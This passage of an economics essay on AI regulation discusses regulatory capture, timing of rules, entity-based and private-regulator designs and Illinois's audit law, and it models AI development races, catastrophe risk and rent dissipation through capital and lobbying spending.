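One of Ball's readers raised a harder problem in a comment on the essay. If a scandal breaks and no agency exists, politicians will pass a new law in a panic. That law will probably be broader than SB 1047, and the same interest groups will pressure whoever enforces it.

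Suppose the agency's overreach adds $8 billion a year to the $15 billion cost of the rule that prevents $20 billion in expected damage. Society then loses $3 billion a year and would be better off with no rule. But if having no agency means a one-in-five chance of a law passed in a panic that costs $40 billion a year more than it saves, the average loss without the agency is $8 billion a year. The flawed agency is then better by $5 billion a year if it removes that risk, and by $1 billion if it only halves it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

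A law passed after a disaster can still be careful if someone has already drafted it, so a bill that fails can be useful later. Congress began considering a new drug law in 1933, and in 1937 a toxic medicine killed about 100 Americans. The law Congress passed in 1938 built on the existing bill and added a requirement that manufacturers show new drugs were safe before selling them.

Public choice applies just as much to people who block rules, so a critic who explains support for a rule by self-interest should be willing to explain opposition to it the same way. In McChesney's account, politicians sell their willingness to leave a company alone, so a decision not to regulate can be as corrupt as a decision to regulate. An official who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason to regulate it leniently. Developers can profit from delay, just as the teachers' unions in Ball's example would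 profit from obstruction.

### When to regulate

In the interview, Ball argued that government should mostly react to problems, because rules written too early could lock in a bad path. Steven Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) gives a reason to worry about waiting. It uses a verbal model, without equations, in which regulation is a race between policymakers who are learning about a technology and an industry that is gaining political power.

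Policymakers do not yet know which rules would be best. They learn mainly by seeing how people use the technology, so they learn faster when the industry grows faster. But growth also makes the industry more powerful. Its power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those voters live, how much money it has, and how much the public likes it. By the time policymakers know which rules are best, the industry may be powerful enough to block them.

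Suppose policymakers need six years to work out a good rule, and the industry will be strong enough to block it after five. If they wait until they are sure, they will be too late. Faster growth might cut the six years to four, but this does not help if it also cuts the five years to three. Callander does not estimate either number for AI, so we cannot tell from his argument how much time is left. He concludes that the problem gets harder the longer policymakers delay.

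Waiting can also lock in a bad path. The first companies to succeed can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers then have a reason to copy that approach, since the standards could put a company that tries something different at a disadvantage. Other approaches may go unexplored even if they are better.

Callander suggests two remedies. Legislators could shape the industry so that the companies with the most money are not the ones with the most jobs and public sympathy. Or they could give responsibility for AI to an independent agency early, while they can still choose which one. Callander accepts that industry might capture the agency. An agency set up before anyone knows what it should do could also become the idle regulator in Ball's story. Legislators could limit it to collecting information until they vote to give it more power, but they would then be voting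 when the industry is stronger, which is what Callander wanted to avoid.

### Designs that limit discretion

One response to the risk that officials may misuse their discretion is to give them less of it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to large companies rather than to particular models. Its sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper argues that the computing power used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's computing threshold. A technical threshold also needs frequent updates, which give an agency room to expand, while a spending threshold should need fewer.

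This would make it harder for an agency to grow as Ball feared, because a company that makes teaching software is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency could still demand more from the companies it does cover. Rent extraction might even become easier, since five to ten rich companies would know that any threatened rule was meant for them. The effect on blame depends on what the companies have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants. If companies only have to disclose information, no official has to approve a model and take the blame for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that their approach could miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread.

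*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes handing much of AI regulation to private regulators. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators that can achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one. For example, a testing company might have to show that it can tell with high confidence whether a model would help terrorists make biological weapons. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be regulated under this system.

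Competition addresses Niskanen's problem. If one regulator charges $100,000 for an audit and a rival charges $60,000, the government learns what audits really cost. But Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. Developers could leave an overcautious regulator, which would counteract regulators' fear of blame, but they could also leave a strict regulator for a lax one. The government would have to watch for this, and Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the poor oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. They also think legislators might take back control after an accident. Politicians could still extract rents by threatening to revoke a regulator's licence, which is valuable, like a taxi licence.

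Illinois has chosen a more modest kind of private oversight. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own published plan. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state agency that administers the law can itself impose only smaller penalties, such as $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement.

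Officials in Illinois cannot block a model under this law, so fear of blame should have little effect on releases. Threatening a penalty is also a poor way to extract favours, since $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Legislators could still threaten to toughen the law. Budgets are a bigger concern, because the Illinois General Assembly lets the state agency charge developers for the cost of administering the law, based on the agency's own estimate. Developers have a clear reason to question whether that estimate is too high, but legislators have less reason to, since developers pay the charge.

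The limits on officials also limit what the law can achieve. Each developer writes its own safety plan, so an auditor may find that a company has followed a weak one. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, which could make it hard for officials to check whether a developer has redacted more than the law allows.

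## How an AI race differs from a contest over rents, and why its waste is hard to measure

The three raffle players spend a total of 60 to win a prize of 90. Even in a more wasteful contest, their total spending would not exceed 90 on average, because a player who expects to lose money can stay out. The players also bear the whole cost themselves.

Neither limit holds if an AI race can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the race adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does 30,000 in damage, of which each player bears 100 and outsiders bear the rest. The expected damage is 300, more than three times the prize. Each player's expected loss is only 1, while competing earns each of them 10 on average, so all three still race. A player who stays out can still suffer from a disaster that the others cause.

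Because a disaster would also harm the competitors, they have some reason to slow down. Recent models disagree about how strong that reason is.

### What it takes to make a developer wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers going through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A developer that chooses a higher share reaches the end of the period sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but has less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out what all three stand to gain.

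Suppose a developer considers finishing a month later. In Gan's main scenario, having to wait for its profits costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff, and the worse odds of winning the prize cost it another 2.5 percent. In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely. But each developer creates only a third of the total danger, so its delay removes only a third of what a month's delay by all three would remove. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (Gan's hazard adds up over time, so that 1 percent a month for a year means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.)

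In symbols, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, and r here is the monthly discount rate, not the decisiveness of a contest. κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent. Under a common rule, all three wait together, so nobody's odds change and the delay removes the full hazard. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent.

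The racing developers spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they spend 0.06 percent on research, take 69 months to finish and run a 6 percent risk. If the rule may delay them by no more than a year, the risk is 47 percent.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. The benefit of delay also depends on developers learning more about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow them down. The common rule maximises the joint payoff of the developers alone. The case for speed would be stronger if that payoff included customers, who would wait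 more than four extra years for the best systems, and weaker if it included everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Developers in Gan's model race because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger its research poses to rivals (the hazard externality). The model can remove these causes one at a time. To remove the contest, Gan awards the prize by lottery, regardless of who finishes first. To remove the externality, Gan makes each developer count all the danger its research adds, including the part its rivals bear.

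| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize awarded by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. The externality triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including the gain from better odds of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, so it explains much but not all of the danger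 in this scenario.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent risk at full speed, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if that change is made first and 20 percent if it is made second. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed did not improve their odds of winning. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

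The contest's large share in the main scenario also results partly from the method. Gan assumed how fast developers race, found that impatience and the externality could not fully explain that speed, and attributed the rest to the contest. If real developers also hurry because they want to beat China, or because they trust themselves more than their rivals, this method would count those motives as part of the contest.

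In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of developers, from 53 percent when two race to 81 percent when four do. A rule that kept a third company out would therefore create a rent for the other two and also make everyone safer, which the theory of regulatory capture would not lead us to expect. This doesn't justify such a rule, since a common limit on speed would reduce the risk much further.

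### Whether a shared danger deters anyone

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies that keep advancing their technology until they stop for good. A company that has stopped still earns money from the technology it has built, but a disaster would end both companies' profits.

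Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 2 percent. If that month adds a 1 percent chance of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If it adds a 3 percent chance, the company would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. In that case, the race ends if each company can see immediately what the other is doing, because either one can stop knowing that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too.

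The race becomes much harder to end when each company is slow to learn whether the other has stopped. Each would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes too long, both may continue until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can change speed at any time while safety improves at a fixed rate. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities again make it harder for them to hold back.

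*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Suppose two companies could each deploy a powerful AI system at a cost of 10. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe and worth 20 to whichever company deploys first, and a 20 percent chance that both companies lose 100. The first to deploy can expect 16 − 10 − 20, or −14, while the other gets no prize and can expect −20. Each would therefore rather deploy than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither did.

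A bigger disaster doesn't change the advantage of going first. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the first company expects −194 and the other −200, so going first is still better by 6, because both face the same danger. Tan calls the range of cases in which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The cancellation depends on comparing only two options, deploying and letting the rival deploy. If a company could get its rival to wait by waiting itself, it would be choosing between −14 and 0, and a bigger disaster would be a stronger reason to wait. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this because they see each other stop. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will not hold back. Which model fits better depends largely on how well AI companies can observe each other and whether they believe a rival would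 respond.

Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while both companies are far from deployment, but expects them to sprint near the end. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the second company received 20 percent of the value of a safe system, the first would expect −17.2 and the second −16.8, so neither would want to go first. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's two-week partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against this, although two weeks is too short for a company to lose much of its position.

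### Publication and the White House Accord

Developers might also slow down without a speed limit if they shared everything they learned. If each of Gan's three developers immediately published its findings on AI capabilities, none could get ahead of the others, and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up all three, so each would bear all the danger its research adds. They would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

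This works only if publication is immediate and complete. A six-month delay gives the publisher a six-month lead, and research that a developer keeps secret gives it a reason to race again. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, which Gan leaves out of the model.

The largest American companies have agreed to something much weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of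 enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the job as done, while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start".

Gan points out that the accord does not cover speed, so each developer still faces the 8.3 percent hurdle. The audits could lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every developer in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be larger if developers did not respond to the extra safety by racing faster, which they do by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort, a common rule would bring the risk down to 4 percent.

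The accord does not require companies to publish the audit results either. A company may therefore still not know how far its rivals have got, and companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know this before they can safely stop.

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk only a little. If one of Gan's developers cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

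### Dividing the waste by the prize

Rent dissipation in the AI race is hard to calculate because nobody can observe either the wasteful spending or the value of the prize.

An estimate of the waste can start with capital spending. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to about $740 billion. The table shows what share of the prize this spending would use up, depending on the size of the prize and how much of the spending is waste.

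| Value of the prize | If all $740bn is waste | If half is waste |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 74% | 37% |
| $5 trillion | 15% | 7% |
| $20 trillion | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Certainly not all of this spending is waste. The same data centres serve paying customers, and Gan's scenario leaves 45 percent of computing power for them even at full speed. Some of the research also leads to products that people want. To measure the waste, we would need to know what the companies would have spent without a race, and we can't learn that from their accounts. The four spenders are also not the same as the competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies. And the table compares one year's spending with a prize that companies may pursue for many years. Five years at this rate would cost $3.7 trillion, far more than the smallest prize in the table.

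Even a perfect measure of wasted money would miss most of what matters in Gan's model. In the raffle, a limit on effort leaves money unspent. In Gan's model, a common rule saves no money on chips, because developers own the same growing stock of computing power whether they race or not. The rule moves that computing power from research to serving customers, and its benefit comes from the lower risk of catastrophe.

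We might try to infer the prize from the spending. If the four companies were equal players in a raffle with decisiveness 1, they would together spend three quarters of the prize, so $740 billion would imply a prize of about $1 trillion. If decisiveness were 0.5, they would spend three eighths of it, and the prize would be about $2 trillion. Nobody knows which figure is right. The method is also circular, because assuming four equal players and a decisiveness of 1 already means assuming that dissipation is 75 percent.

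Company valuations don't show how large the prize is either. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If that were purely the value of its chance of winning, the prize would be worth $5.6 trillion if the chance were one in four, or $2.8 trillion if it were one in two. But OpenAI also has an ordinary business with paying customers, and investors do not say how much of the valuation is for that. For a government that wants an advantage over rival states, the prize has no market price.

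Gan has the same difficulty. The assumed racing speed fixes only the product κπ, at 0.0375. Gan chose a prize share of 50 percent, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. But the same speed is consistent with a prize share of 75 percent and a lead that multiplies the odds by only 1.8, or with a prize share of 25 percent and a multiplier of 6. The difference matters for policy because sharing the prize does most good if the prize is large, while making it easier for customers to switch to a later product does most good if an early lead is decisive.

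### The Tullock paradox

The waste from lobbying is also hard to measure, even though lobbying seems easier to measure than a technology race. Tullock observed that spending on lobbying looks small next to the rents at stake, which is now called the Tullock paradox.

Suppose AI companies spend $500 million a year on lobbying and election campaigns, and that this wins them a safety rule worth $10 billion a year, as in the earlier break-even example. Their spending would be only 5 percent of the rent. Four equal companies in a raffle with decisiveness 1 would spend $7.5 billion in total. We could explain the lower figure by assuming either that extra spending hardly affects the outcome, with a decisiveness of about 0.07, or that decisiveness is still 1 but the companies expect a rent of only about $670 million.

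Another explanation is that a rule that helps all established developers gives each of them a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. Some of the spending may also be hard to see. US companies have to report what they spend on lobbying Congress, and the political committees known as super PACs have to name their donors, but many nonprofits that campaign on policy don't have to name theirs. A company can also win influence by funding research or hiring former officials, and no lobbying report would list that as spending to obtain a rule.

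AI companies can therefore spend little on politics even when they expect large rents from regulation. The amounts suggest that most of the waste would be in capital spending. If 1 percent of the $740 billion in capital spending were waste, that would be $7.4 billion, or about fifteen times the political spending in this example.
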